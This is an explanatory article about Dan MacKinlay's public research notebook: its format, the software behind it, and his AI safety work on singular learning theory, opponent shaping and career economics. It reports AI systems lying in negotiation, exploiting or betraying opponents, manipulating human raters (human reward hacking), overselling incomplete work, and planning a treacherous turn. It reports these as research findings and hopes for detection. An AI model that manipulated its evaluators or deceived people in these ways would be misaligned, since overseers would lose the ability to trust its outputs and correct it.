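# Dan MacKinlay's public research notebook and its pages on AI safety

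## Who Dan MacKinlay is and what the notebook contains

Dan MacKinlay is an Australian researcher in machine learning and statistics who publishes his working notes on a website under his own name. He is the site's only author, and it consists mostly of topic pages that he keeps adding to, along with some finished essays. Many of the recent pages concern AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Other pages cover statistics, economics, software, health, music and many other subjects.

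### His scientific work

Two papers from 2025 give an idea of what MacKinlay does as a scientist. *PC-SRGAN* describes a neural network that fills in the detail of coarse simulations of physical systems while keeping the results consistent with physics. *Gaussian Ensemble Belief Propagation* is about inferring unknown quantities in systems with very many variables, when the statistician can run the system but cannot look inside it. Both appear in a bibliographic database of computer scientists under *Daniel MacKinlay*, in a list of at least 22 papers from 2017 to 2025. (The number of separate works is probably smaller. The database enters *PC-SRGAN* twice, once as a preprint from May and once as a journal article from December.)

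MacKinlay has worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A script he posted in October 2024 carries a CSIRO copyright notice, and he names CSIRO as his organisation in *Dan Mackinlay*, an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The profile links to an essay in which he discusses a method from a 2025 conference, so he almost certainly wrote the profile in 2025 or later. Neither document gives the date he joined CSIRO.

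As a student he worked in neighbouring fields, writing an honours thesis on economic models for Australian fisheries policy and then a master's thesis, with the professors Didier Sornette and Sara van de Geer, on Hawkes processes. These are statistical models in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as when one person sharing a post prompts others to share it. The master's thesis deals with a problem that arises when background conditions also change. For example, a post that spreads because readers pass it on can look much like one that many people happened to find on the same busy day. In a later forum discussion about modelling the growth of computing for AI, MacKinlay suggested adding software progress as a self-exciting term "like the Hawkes process".

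### What is on the site

In a stored December 2025 version of the site's front page, *Welcome to Dan’s brain*, MacKinlay says he regularly copies the contents of his head onto the internet because they are not useful if they stay there. He describes the result as a "higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays" on whatever distracted him into taking notes.

The notebook covers a wide range of subjects. *Score matching* explains a statistical technique for learning the shape of a probability distribution from noisy samples. *Macroeconomics* discusses, among other things, the poor forecasting record of a standard family of economic models. *Bahasa Indonesia* collects resources for learning Indonesian, including a widely used dictionary app that MacKinlay finds full of advertising. *Fish shell* is about a program for typing commands into a computer, and *Sleep* covers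 melatonin, light-therapy lamps and fasting as a remedy for jet lag.

The front page puts all of this in one long list, where unrelated topics can appear next to each other. For example, notes on the citation manager Zotero and a page on reforming peer review sit on either side of a page on estimating the local learning coefficient, a number that measures how complex a trained model effectively is near its current parameters. *Function approximation and interpolation* appears twice in a row, with two different summaries. MacKinlay is the site's only editor, which is presumably why the two entries haven't been merged.

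The notebook also includes pages that aren't notes on a topic, such as *Garbled highlights from Neurips 2025*, a report from one of the main machine-learning conferences. There are pages for MacKinlay's own music projects, a list of what he is reading and writing, and a set of Zen koans about AI. He also posts research proposals, including one from a failed application. Journals don't publish proposals of that kind, and most researchers keep theirs private. This one sets out two lines of work: making human oversight of AI robust to bias and estimating the local learning coefficient.

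The front page's entry for *Quarto integrated website system*, a page about the software behind the site, mentions a "million‑word blog" that takes a long time to build and load. That is about the length of ten books. It is a round figure given in passing, and it covers everything on the site, from headaches to neural networks, so it doesn't show how much MacKinlay has written on AI safety.

### Notebook pages, essays, posts and wikis

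MacKinlay calls his pages notebooks and essays, and the collection a blog. Readers who find his work on a forum see it as a forum post. These terms overlap in ordinary use, but one can distinguish them by whether the text changes after publication and who may change it.

| Form | What it is | Does the text change after publication? | Who may change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook page | Notes, links and references on one topic, kept at one address | Yes, for as long as the topic interests the author | The author |
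| Essay | A page that argues one point from start to finish | Little, since the author offers it as finished | The author |
| Blog post | A dated entry in a series, newest first | By custom, no | The author |
| Forum post | A text on a shared site where readers vote and comment | Sometimes | The author, while readers add comments underneath |
| Wiki | A set of linked topic pages | Yes | Many users |

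The notebook page is the least familiar of these, though MacKinlay did not invent it. Alex Reinhart keeps public notebooks on statistics and history, and cheerfully admits to having stolen the idea from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Reinhart had more than 1,100 scientific articles in his collection by early 2017, and he wants to be able to find what he once knew about a topic he last cared about years ago. His notebooks are in the first place a service to his own memory. MacKinlay's stated reason points the other way, towards getting ideas out of his head and in front of somebody else, and a reader can reasonably expect a bit more explanation from notes written for that purpose. (Only a bit. He does call them half-finished.)

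Quarto's *Creating a Blog*, part of the manual for the software MacKinlay uses, defines a blog as a collection of posts plus a page that lists them in reverse chronological order. The date matters because readers take a post as a record of what its author thought that day. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison started a series of "guides" on his own site and distinguished their chapters from ordinary posts. He plans to keep updating the chapters and gives their dates less prominence, while a post stays as it was first published.

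The freezing is only a custom, though. A blogger can rewrite an old post, and readers may never find out. *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure* (2026), a paper about preserving scholarly blogs, points out that blog feeds (the machine-readable lists that other programs use to pick up new posts) have no standard way of marking which version of a post they carry. It proposes linking each version to the one before it.

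MacKinlay also revises his forum posts after publishing them. He posted *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* began as a draft for an event that encourages members to share unfinished writing, and he later edited it for style. One commenter asked how the argument would apply to someone who donates to animal welfare and is thinking of working on AI. MacKinlay replied that he had sidestepped such comparisons by converting all impact into dollars of donations, and that this step had introduced hidden subjective judgements. The exchange remains below the post, so later readers can see this limitation of the model.

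The same piece is a good example of an essay. Its title states a claim, and the text builds up to it in three steps. MacKinlay starts with Alice, an invented software engineer in her mid-thirties who is considering six months without pay to look for a job in AI safety, and works out how likely success must be for the gamble to be worthwhile. He then asks how many such people the field as a whole should want to try. Finally, he has Alice count only the good she would do beyond what the next-best candidate would have done in the same job. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the usual career advice does more good than harm without data on how often people succeed and how much candidates differ in ability, and those data are not available. Unlike a notebook page, the essay needs to be read in order, because the third step is hard to follow without the first.

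LessWrong's topic pages, which its users can edit, are an example of a wiki. LessWrong is a public discussion forum where much writing appears on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In June 2023, the topic page *Singular Learning Theory* described a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. At that time, the page's first word was "Singluar", and its latest edit was by a user named DanielFilan. By late August 2026, the spelling was correct and the latest edit was by someone else.

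MacKinlay also has a page on singular learning theory. His site looks much like a wiki, with a large set of pages titled by topic, but only he can edit it. Errors, whether misspellings or more serious mistakes, remain until he notices them or somebody tells him. However, nobody else can tone down his opinions, and he can publish half-formed ideas without first persuading other editors.

### From art reviews to AI safety

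The oldest entries on the December 2025 front page are reviews of art festivals and exhibitions, many of them devoted to electronic art. They cover Electrofringe in Newcastle and the Jakarta Biennale in 2009, Transmediale in Berlin in 2010, and group shows by the electronic-art network Dorkbot in 2011 and 2012. One early review is about a robot in a lace-trimmed bustle that talked with passers-by like ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

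These years are when the events took place, and the web pages may be newer. Two of the reviews are labelled with the names of magazines, *Realtime* and *Sentap!*, where they presumably first appeared, and MacKinlay could have put them online at any time afterwards. His writing on the site therefore goes back to about 2009, but it is still unclear when he started the site.

MacKinlay built the site with blogdown, a tool that makes web pages from R Markdown documents, before moving to Quarto, a newer system for technical publishing. He released the script he wrote for the move, *Migrate from blogdown to quarto* (2024), on 7 October 2024, but its copyright line is from 2023, so he probably moved the site in one of those two years. The script carries over both an original date and a "modified" date for each page, which means that he was already tracking revisions under the old software. It can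 also read files with a plainer kind of header than blogdown normally uses. That may be a relic of an even earlier system, but he doesn't name one in the script.

The label "notebook" is MacKinlay's own. In an example program for his page on Monte Carlo gradient estimation, he links to an address that contains the word. Earlier names for the site are harder to trace, because neither that program nor the front page gives a date for the address or lists a previous one.

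It is also hard to tell when AI safety became a main theme. The front-page list has no dates, though it seems to run roughly from new to old. In December 2025, the label "AI safety" appeared on all of the first five entries, seven of the first ten, and none of the last eighty. This only shows what MacKinlay was focusing on by the end of 2025, because he could have started many of those pages years before and revised them recently.

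Only the later steps have firm dates. In 2025 he wrote *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, an essay about learning that accounts for how one's own actions change what another learner will learn. His Future of Life Institute profile links to it. In the essay he introduced himself as "an ML guy, but not an RL guy", meaning that he knew machine learning in general but not reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. He called the essay an attempt to educate himself and asked readers to find the errors. On 19 October 2025 he posted a script for exporting references from a shared library named "journal_of_alignment".

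By December the front page also listed *Hanging out my shingle*, a notice that he had declined a post he had pursued for a decade and was offering to consult on AI safety from February 2026. The front page's summary does not name the post, so it leaves open whether the decision was related to CSIRO. In 2026 he has also been writing on LessWrong for the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal he is helping to set up.

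MacKinlay explains his turn to AI safety in his profile for the Future of Life Institute. He begins with the obvious reason, that he would like to go on existing. His larger reason comes from ecology. He argues that when more cognitively powerful organisms appeared in the past, they sometimes reshaped whole ecosystems, and that the large animals living in a region when humans arrived often fared badly. He expects machine intelligence that matches or exceeds our own to be even more disruptive, because it will arrive in the most interconnected world there has ever been.

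MacKinlay does not defend this analogy in the profile. One fair objection is that people build AI systems and choose what to train them for, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. His own research interest is related to that objection. He hopes that powerful models might "co-evolve" with people, and he thinks good outcomes are possible if the two sides keep dealing with each other. If they meet only once, he sees no reason for the stronger side to cooperate.

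## How a notebook page is written, labelled and revised

Each notebook page starts as a text file, with the title, topic labels and dates in a block of settings at the top and MacKinlay's notes below. Quarto turns the file into a web page, and the notebook's front page lists it with its title, usually a subtitle, a one-sentence summary beginning with "Wherein", and its labels.

### The parts of a page

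*Singular Learning Theory* was the hundredth entry on *Welcome to Dan's brain* in December 2025. Its title is the standard name of the theory, the term most people would search for. It has no subtitle, but its companion page, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient*, is subtitled "Singular Learning Theory's prodigy".

Some of the subtitles are jokes and some are practical. The subtitle of *AI Safety* is "Getting ready for the grown-ups to arrive", which doesn't help readers find the page. The subtitle of *Continual learning in neural nets* lists "catastrophic forgetting" and "lifelong learning", terms researchers also use for the problem or the work on it, so readers who know the subject by either name can tell they have found the right page.

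The "Wherein" sentence imitates the chapter headings of old novels. The one for *Singular Learning Theory* is quite informative, as it identifies the mathematics (algebraic geometry), the object of study (the loss surface of a neural network, meaning the network's error at every possible setting of its parameters) and the resulting quantity (the local learning coefficient). Other summaries are less useful to someone searching the notebook. The one for *AI Zen Koans* reads, in full, "Wherein a temple bell is heard as a decaying loss," and the one for *AI Safety* mentions seven domains of risk but lists only two.

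The notes come next, in what MacKinlay calls "an informal, chatty style". To cite a publication, he types a short key beginning with "@", which the software replaces with a citation. The opponent-shaping essay cites two papers from 2018 with the same first author, Jakob Foerster, and the citations include the second author's name to distinguish them. The software appears to have added those names, since few people would bother to do it by hand.

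MacKinlay keeps his references in Zotero. His page about it, subtitled "The adequate citation tool", describes a browser button that saves an article to the library. The references may be the most valuable part of a page for a reader who arrives from a search, because they lead to work that other people have checked.

A page may also have a list of links headed "Suspiciously similar content". MacKinlay published the program that chooses them as *use vector embedding to note "similar posts" on my quarto site*, and last changed it in February 2025. The program joins a page's title, labels and text, and keeps only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is perhaps 400 words. A language model on his own computer converts this text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The program then finds the other pages with the closest lists, drops any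 that are not similar enough, and adds at most eight links.

The program reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so the links for a long page depend on its title, labels and opening paragraphs, even if the most relevant passage is halfway down. The method should work well for *Singular Learning Theory* and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient*, which have the same ten labels.

### How labels join subjects

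A page can have as many labels as MacKinlay likes. *Causal abstraction*, which is about relating a coarse description of a system to its detailed mechanisms, has sixteen, including AI safety, statistics, causality and time series. A statistician following the time-series label can therefore come across a page on AI safety.

The first hundred entries on the December 2025 front page run from *Top influences of 2025* to *Singular Learning Theory*. Twenty-eight of them have the AI safety label. The table gives the six labels that appear most often with it, plus statistics for comparison.

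| Label | Among the 28 entries with the AI safety label | Among the other 72 entries |
|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 22 | 15 |
| economics | 19 | 16 |
| mind | 16 | 15 |
| language | 14 | 11 |
| neural nets | 14 | 15 |
| wonk | 12 | 11 |
| statistics | 5 | 19 |

MacKinlay puts the machine learning label on nearly four-fifths of his AI safety entries and about a fifth of the rest. He puts the economics label on about two-thirds of the AI safety entries and a bit under a quarter of the rest, so he evidently treats AI safety as a matter of incentives and markets as well as algorithms. He also uses the label "wonk" for policy and institutions, among other things. The statistics label is slightly rarer on AI safety entries than on others, which is surprising because he is a statistician. *Causal abstraction* is one of only five entries labelled both AI safety and statistics.

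The count of 28 is probably too low, because five relevant pages lack the AI safety label. They are *AI evals*, about testing AI systems; *Agent foundations*, about the theory of goal-directed systems; *ILIAD2*, a conference report that discusses singular learning theory; and two research proposals, one on AI systems that manipulate the people who rate them and the other on AI persuasion spreading through a population. Including them would bring the total to 33. Anyone browsing by label alone would miss both proposals, which are among the most direct statements of what MacKinlay wants to work on.

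Some of the labels are private jokes. "Computers are awful" and "computers are awful together", which covers networks and shared machines, are easy enough to interpret. "Faster pussycat" is on the pages *AI Safety*, *Zotero* and *Fish shell*, and a stranger would have trouble working out what they have in common.

### The software and its costs

MacKinlay describes Quarto as "easy on me, albeit hard on my computer". Besides the long build times, he has had trouble with its preview mode, which is supposed to show the finished page during editing. In notes from October 2024, he complained of "many weird bugs and misfeatures" in this mode and said he dealt with them by repeatedly restarting it. He had also switched off as many of its automatic features as he could, which reduced memory use and helped ensure that he was seeing the current version of his page. He tried to automate the restarts,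 but parts of Quarto kept running after he tried to stop it, so he continued to restart it by hand.

*Migration to Quarto* (2026), an account of moving another personal site to the same software, also reports that the preview can take minutes on a large site, and adds that Quarto's developers are working on the problem. It still calls Quarto "unbeatable for scientific and reproducible content". MacKinlay's pages are full of equations, code and citations, so he has good reason to put up with the delays.

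He has automated some of the other chores. For example, one program finds the first suitable image on each finished page, shrinks it, and records it as the page's thumbnail.

### AI assistance in the writing

MacKinlay describes his use of AI in writing most fully in the acknowledgements of the opponent-shaping essay. He gave Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 his main points, and it expanded them into drafts, which he completely rewrote "because its prose is painful". He found it much better at criticising the document's structure, and he tells readers they can thank it for the appendices, which could mean that Gemini wrote them or only that it suggested having them. OpenAI's ChatGPT o3 checked the mathematics. Juan Duque, the lead author of the method that the essay explains, answered MacKinlay's questions about it.

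That account covers one essay, but a program from the previous year could affect every page on the site. In *Quarto GPT massage*, MacKinlay (2024) published code that sends the text of each source file in a folder to ChatGPT for editing. He tells the model to correct spelling and grammar, replace the passive voice where appropriate, simplify convoluted sentences and clear up ambiguous pronouns, without making the tone formal or changing quotations. If it can't easily fix a sentence, it should mark the place with "TODO" and "clarify", so ChatGPT may have written any such marks that visitors find on a half-finished page.

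The program checks the model's work only by length. If the new text is more than 10% longer or shorter than the old, the program rejects it and leaves the file unchanged. This would catch a model that summarised a page or lost half of it, but it would miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as deleting the word "not". On a 5,000-word page, it could also miss the loss of a whole paragraph.

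Long pages carry another risk. The program cuts them into pieces of up to about 3,500 tokens, and the model edits each piece without the others as context. MacKinlay has asked the model to clarify phrases like "this method", but if a piece opens with that phrase, the model may fill in the wrong method because the right one was named in an earlier piece.

The published code doesn't show how many pages MacKinlay ran it on, or how carefully he read the results. His instructions include a placeholder for other people's requirements, so he may have tidied the code for sharing and used a somewhat different version himself.

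It is unclear who writes the "Wherein" sentences. The program edits the notes, but its instructions include nothing about summaries, and the front page doesn't credit anyone. The sentences are very uniform in style, which could come from MacKinlay parodying old novels or from a language model he told to do so. Until he says which, a careful reader wouldn't quote a "Wherein" sentence as MacKinlay's own words.

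### Dates and old versions

The front page gives no dates, but its list is probably ordered by latest revision, so a page near the top may be an old one that MacKinlay has just returned to. Quarto puts a blog's newest posts first, going by either their original date or their modification date. By October 2024, MacKinlay was already directing people to advice about Quarto on his blog. In December 2025, his Quarto page was fourteen places above *Generative AI workflows and hacks 2025*, which he presumably started later. If the list followed the original dates, the Quarto page would be the lower of the two.

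The wording and links on a page can change while its modification date stays the same, unless MacKinlay corrects the date afterwards. When the ChatGPT program edits a page, it records the time in a separate field called "llmupdated" without updating the modification date. The program for related links doesn't update that date either, and it recalculates the links for every page in its index, including pages whose notes haven't changed.

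Both programs save the new version over the old one. MacKinlay may well keep earlier versions privately, as most programmers do, but readers can't get them from the front page. The stored copy from December 2025 has titles, summaries and labels, but none of the notes. Anyone who cites a page should therefore give the date they read it and save a copy in a public web archive, because the address leads only to the latest version.

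### When somebody has already cited a mistake

A hypothetical mistake on a real page shows how this could go wrong. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient* describes a program that samples parameter settings near those of a trained network. Apart from a term that keeps the samples close to the trained network, the program weights each setting *w* in proportion to exp(−*nβL*(*w*)). *n* is the number of training examples, *L*(*w*) is the average error, and *β* is the "inverse temperature", which controls how strongly the weights favour settings with low error. The page's summary gives *β* as 1/log *n*.

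Suppose an early version had left out the word "inverse" and set the temperature itself to 1/log *n*. Then *β*, which is one divided by the temperature, would be log *n*. With 10,000 training examples, *β* would be about 9.2 instead of 0.11, roughly 85 times too large. An alert reader might notice the mistake, because the summary also calls the distribution "hot" and this value makes it cold, but a student in a hurry might copy the setting, publish the resulting estimates and cite the page.

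MacKinlay then spots the error and adds the missing word. Because he corrects the page in place, every later visitor gets the right formula, but the student isn't told about the change. Someone who checks the student's citation finds a correct page and will probably conclude that the student copied it wrongly. A new modification date, if visible, would show only that something had changed. The summary is separate from the notes, so it may need its own correction.

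The automatic editing would probably not help. MacKinlay asks the model to improve the language but does not ask it to check facts. The editing could even have caused the mistake, since dropping one word is far too small a change to trigger the 10% limit.

The student is partly to blame. MacKinlay openly calls his notebooks half-finished, and a setting that determines a study's results should come from the original research, which a page's references help people find. But he could protect readers like the student with very little effort by adding a dated line at the foot of the page with the old wording and the new. The student could then find the error, and everyone else could see where it came from.

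## How the notebook connects machine learning to AI risk

The local learning coefficient, the number that the student in the example got wrong, comes from one of several technical theories that MacKinlay applies to AI safety. He also uses opponent shaping to think about manipulation, and a model of job searches to ask how many people should be trying to work on AI safety.

### Singular learning theory

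A toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and should return the input unchanged, has many correct settings. Both parameters can be 1, but 2 and ½ or 10 and 1/10 work equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish these settings. Statisticians call such a model singular, and real neural networks are singular too. In a regular model, every setting behaves differently, and the error rises in all directions from the best one, like the sides of a bowl. Many classical formulas for comparing models assume this shape, so they can't be trusted for neural networks.

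The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how far a network departs from the bowl. It describes the region of settings near the trained one whose error is at most a small tolerance *ε* higher. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as *ε*^λ. A regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2, so with two parameters λ = 1. The toy network also has two parameters, but its error rises only when they move off the curve *ab* = 1, not along it, so its λ is ½. Making *ε* 100 times smaller reduces the volume 100-fold for the regular model but only 10-fold for the toy network.

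Some directions are nearly flat, with error that grows as the fourth power of the distance instead of the square. Each of these adds ¼ to λ instead of ½, so λ can be less than half the number of parameters that matter. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a LessWrong post, uses this to place λ between *d*₁/2 and *d*₁/2 + (*d* − *d*₁)/4, where *d*₁ is the number of directions, out of *d*, in which the error curves upward like a bowl. For a million parameters with 10,000 curved directions, λ could be anywhere from 5,000 to 252,500, so researchers still need to estimate it.

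Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, do this by sampling. Their program starts at the trained parameters *w*\* and takes many small steps. Each step moves downhill in error, adds some random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards *w*\* so that they don't wander off to a different solution. The estimate is

λ ≈ *nβ* × (average error of the samples − error at *w*\*),

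where *n* is again the number of training examples and *β* the inverse temperature. The formula works because, if volume grows as *ε*^λ, the samples have an average excess error of about λ/(*nβ*). With 10,000 examples and *β* = 1/log *n*, *nβ* is about 1,086. If the error is 0.20 at the trained parameters and averages 0.25 over the samples, λ comes out at about 54.

Safety researchers want this number because two networks can do equally well on a test after learning different things. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland hopes the theory will show when a test result predicts a model's behaviour after release. He also hopes it will "someday" help detect a model that is planning a treacherous turn, which means cooperating only until it can gain by stopping. Other researchers track λ during training, where a jump may mark a change in how the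 network solves its task. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the estimate to systems that learn from reward. MacKinlay wanted to join this work. On *Welcome to Dan's brain*, he names Daniel Murfet, one of the inventors of the sampling method, as his partner for the λ half of his failed proposal.

The estimates depend on settings that shouldn't matter, including *β*, which cancels out in theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that the choice of *β* affects the estimates in practice, and that 1/log *n*, the only value with a theoretical justification, was too small for stable estimates in its experiments. The summary of MacKinlay's page uses 1/log *n*, so a reader studying a large language model can't simply copy that value. The 2025 paper also reports estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions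 of parameters, and calls them unrealistic.

The sampler's other settings also affect the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that when only the sampler was changed, the estimate of λ for one trained model varied log-linearly with the strength of the pull towards *w*\*. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size had to vary 300-fold between experiments to keep the calculation stable. MacKinlay's page favours a sampler that adapts the step size for each parameter. That sampler did best in *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark on simplified "linear" networks for which mathematicians can calculate λ exactly. Nobody has a full theoretical explanation of why such samplers work, though.

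Comparing two models under identical settings is therefore more reliable than trusting a single value of λ. Even a perfectly accurate value would leave most of the safety problem unsolved, because λ measures how complex a solution is, and a deceptive model needn't be unusually complex.

### Opponent shaping

While singular learning theory deals with one network at a time, MacKinlay's essay on opponent shaping is about learning systems that interact. Its main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, although both do better if both cooperate. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the other player as part of a fixed environment, and two such learners almost always end up defecting. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues built an agent that anticipates how its opponent will learn from each move. Agents using their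 method, LOLA, learned to cooperate, but the method requires noisy, compute-intensive calculations, and the agent has to see all of its opponent's parameters.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way. They use the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better it is for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. As MacKinlay presents the rule, the agent replaces its own advantage with

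*A*\* = *A*_own + *βγ* (Σ_{*k*<*t*} *γ*^{*t*−*k*} *A*_own,*k*) · *A*_other.

The sum runs over the agent's own advantages at earlier steps *k*, and the discount factor *γ* makes older ones count less. The coefficient *β* sets how much weight the agent gives to influencing the other player, and is unrelated to the inverse temperature above. The agent makes an action more likely if *A*\* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

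Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for the other player, with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2, one step ago, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and *A*\* = −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.62. The agent learns to cooperate, even though its own advantage from cooperating is negative. If the earlier advantage was −2, *A*\* is −2.62, and the agent learns to stop cooperating faster than an ordinary learner would. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to something close to tit-for-tat, where a player copies the other's last move.

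MacKinlay thinks the same mathematics could describe an AI system manipulating a person. How much the system tries to influence the person depends on *β*, and how well it succeeds depends on how accurately it estimates what is good for them. He cites a 2020 experiment in which Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained programs to steer people's choices in simple games. The programs were trained against a neural network that imitated human learners, because training took millions of rounds, too many for volunteers to play. The strategies then worked on real people. One program, trained to maximise its own earnings, built up players' trust and then betrayed it. Another, trained for fairness, led players to more equal outcomes. Neither program used opponent shaping, and MacKinlay knew of no test of it on people.

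His account of the treacherous turn is less convincing. He suggests that if *γ* is close to 1, so that the distant future matters to the agent, it may gain by rewarding a naive opponent for a long time and exploiting it later. But in the formula, a good shared history makes the agent favour actions that help the other player, not betray it. Something else has to cause the turn, such as a known last round or an opponent who keeps cooperating whatever the agent does. MacKinlay leaves the conditions for the turn to future work.

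MacKinlay also expects large groups to need laws, markets and social norms, because 1,000 agents that each model every other agent would need 999,000 models between them. He goes too far when he says this burden "formally demonstrates" that reciprocity fails at scale, since he has already explained that agents can avoid much of it by sharing models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule for any number of players, which adds up the others' advantages. MacKinlay's better argument is that each agent would need a lot of experience with all the others before it learned whom to reward.

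These inferences need strong assumptions. Both players must be trying to maximise their long-run reward, and the opponent must choose higher-reward actions more often, according to a particular formula. The agent must also know the opponent's rewards and estimate its own advantages well. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that a related method's results in games with hidden roles are sensitive to the quality of the agent's value estimates. If the opponent is a person, the agent isn't told their rewards, which may also change partway through the interaction.

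MacKinlay says he is not a reinforcement-learning specialist, and he invited readers to find his errors. One is in his account of a game about harvesting a shared resource. He writes that two opponent-shaping agents persuaded five others to preserve the resource, but the caption he reproduces describes five shaping agents facing two exploiters. Two agents reforming five would be much stronger evidence of influence than five resisting two.

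### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tried opponent shaping on language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedy. The researchers then applied Advantage Alignment, and the models learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game of dividing items, the models achieved about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation while giving up little to opponents that always defected.

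The same team also trained an ordinary learner against a fixed opponent in a negotiation game. The learner began to profit against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, after about 150 training steps, sometimes by lying about its hand. It learned to cooperate when it faced the Advantage Alignment agents instead. This is encouraging, but the team used only the six most cooperative agents from eight training runs, and every game had two players. Duque and Aghajohari are also among the authors, so an independent group still needs to repeat the test.

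Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show that a model can also shape its opponent's learning in order to exploit it. They used a different algorithm, in which one model, the shaper, updates only after observing several of its opponent's updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up with 1 point each per round. A shaper got 3.96 and held its opponent to 0.10, so the opponent had learned to keep cooperating with a player that almost always defected. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of encouragement before the shaper could exploit them. This result is much closer to MacKinlay's story about trust and betrayal than the Advantage Alignment formula is.

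In a game where both players gain most by coordinating, the shaper instead raised both scores from 1.30 to 3.96. All of these results come from one small model choosing between two moves. They show that a language model can shape another learner, but they are weak evidence about conversations with people.

### Human reward hacking

In MacKinlay's page *Human reward hacking*, the opponent is a person. The term refers to an AI system winning approval by influencing the people who judge it rather than by doing the task better. According to the page's summary, a system might use timing, rapport and presentation so that evaluators learn to prefer its output.

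The page proposes measuring the gap between approval and "gold", a trusted check of whether the work is correct. Suppose raters approve 60% of a system's answers in January and 80% in June, while experts find that 55% and then 56% are correct. The gap has grown from 5 points to 24. Someone who looked only at the ratings would think the system had improved a lot.

There are good reasons to watch for such a gap. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation. Systems can learn to score well on a stand-in without doing what people want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models often oversell sloppy or incomplete work, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard for a program to check. A gold check is also most expensive for these tasks.

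The gap could grow even if the system hasn't changed its raters. It may have learned to write confidently, which would impress a new rater just as much. One test would be to show the same answers to experienced and new raters. If only the experienced raters approve of the bad answers, the system has probably shaped their judgment. MacKinlay's proposal on "non-consensual human hacking" adds limits on how often overseers must audit a system and a training penalty for manipulating raters.

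### Career moves into AI safety

In his career essay, MacKinlay turns from AI systems to the people who might work on them. Alice, the software engineer, compares what her job search costs with what it can be expected to gain. The following rule is a reconstruction from MacKinlay's verbal description. The search is worthwhile if

*r* · *p* · Δ*u*/*ρ* > *c*,

where *r* is the number of applications she can make per year, *p* is the chance that any one of them succeeds, and *c* is the yearly cost of searching. Δ*u* is what she would gain each year from the new job, including the value she places on doing good. Dividing by her discount rate *ρ* turns that yearly gain into a single present value.

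For illustration, let Alice make 24 applications a year, gain $60,000 a year from the job, discount at ⅓ and lose $50,000 a year while searching. The job is then worth $180,000 to her, and she breaks even if *p* is about 1.2%. With those odds, a six-month search fails about 87% of the time. So it can be rational for Alice to try something that will very probably fail, and a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that her advisers were wrong. (It may be higher still, since MacKinlay treats applications as independent, and an employer's reason for rejecting her may well apply at the next place.)

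Whether the field should want many Alices depends on how much candidates differ. In a simple model, an employer fills one vacancy with the best applicant. If talent follows an exponential distribution, where outstanding people are rare, the best of 10 applicants is on average 2.9 times as good as a typical one, the best of 100 is 5.2 times as good, and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times as good. Each tenfold increase in applicants adds the same modest amount, while the number of failed searches grows about tenfold. But in a distribution with a heavy enough tail, where a few people are worth hundreds of others, each tenfold increase could triple the value of the best applicant. A huge pool might then be worth the extra failed searches.

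Even so, people might keep applying for too long. In MacKinlay's example, each failed search costs the field $18,000 in donations that Alice stops making. Alice will apply as long as one more application is worth at least $690 to her. In one heavy-tailed version, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people have a private reason to keep joining until there are more than 178,000. These figures come from invented inputs and are not a forecast. MacKinlay asks employers to publish their acceptance rates, and advises people like Alice to apply for a few jobs before leaving the one they have.

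The most serious objection in the comments came from the reader who donates to animal welfare. MacKinlay conceded that he had sidestepped the problem. He also questioned whether animal welfare and AI safety can be traded against each other, because they may rest on different moral systems. He still thought it useful to ask who else would do the work. Someone better suited to animal welfare might take over that work while the commenter moved to AI, though MacKinlay doubted that people arrange such swaps efficiently.

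Another commenter thought the amount of mathematics would keep many people, including them, from engaging with the main claims. They also found that the accompanying calculator's headline numbers didn't change with its inputs. In his replies on the forum, MacKinlay agreed that the dense post contained a simpler one, said he was trying to write it with a colleague, and thanked the commenter for the bug report.

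## How the notebook compares with blogs, forums and journals, and who uses it

MacKinlay has also posted at least two of his notebook essays on forums, the one on opponent shaping on LessWrong and the one on career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum. These cross-posts, which are copies or shortened versions that link to the original, reach people who would probably never open his website, but both essays lost something in the move.

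### What changes on a forum

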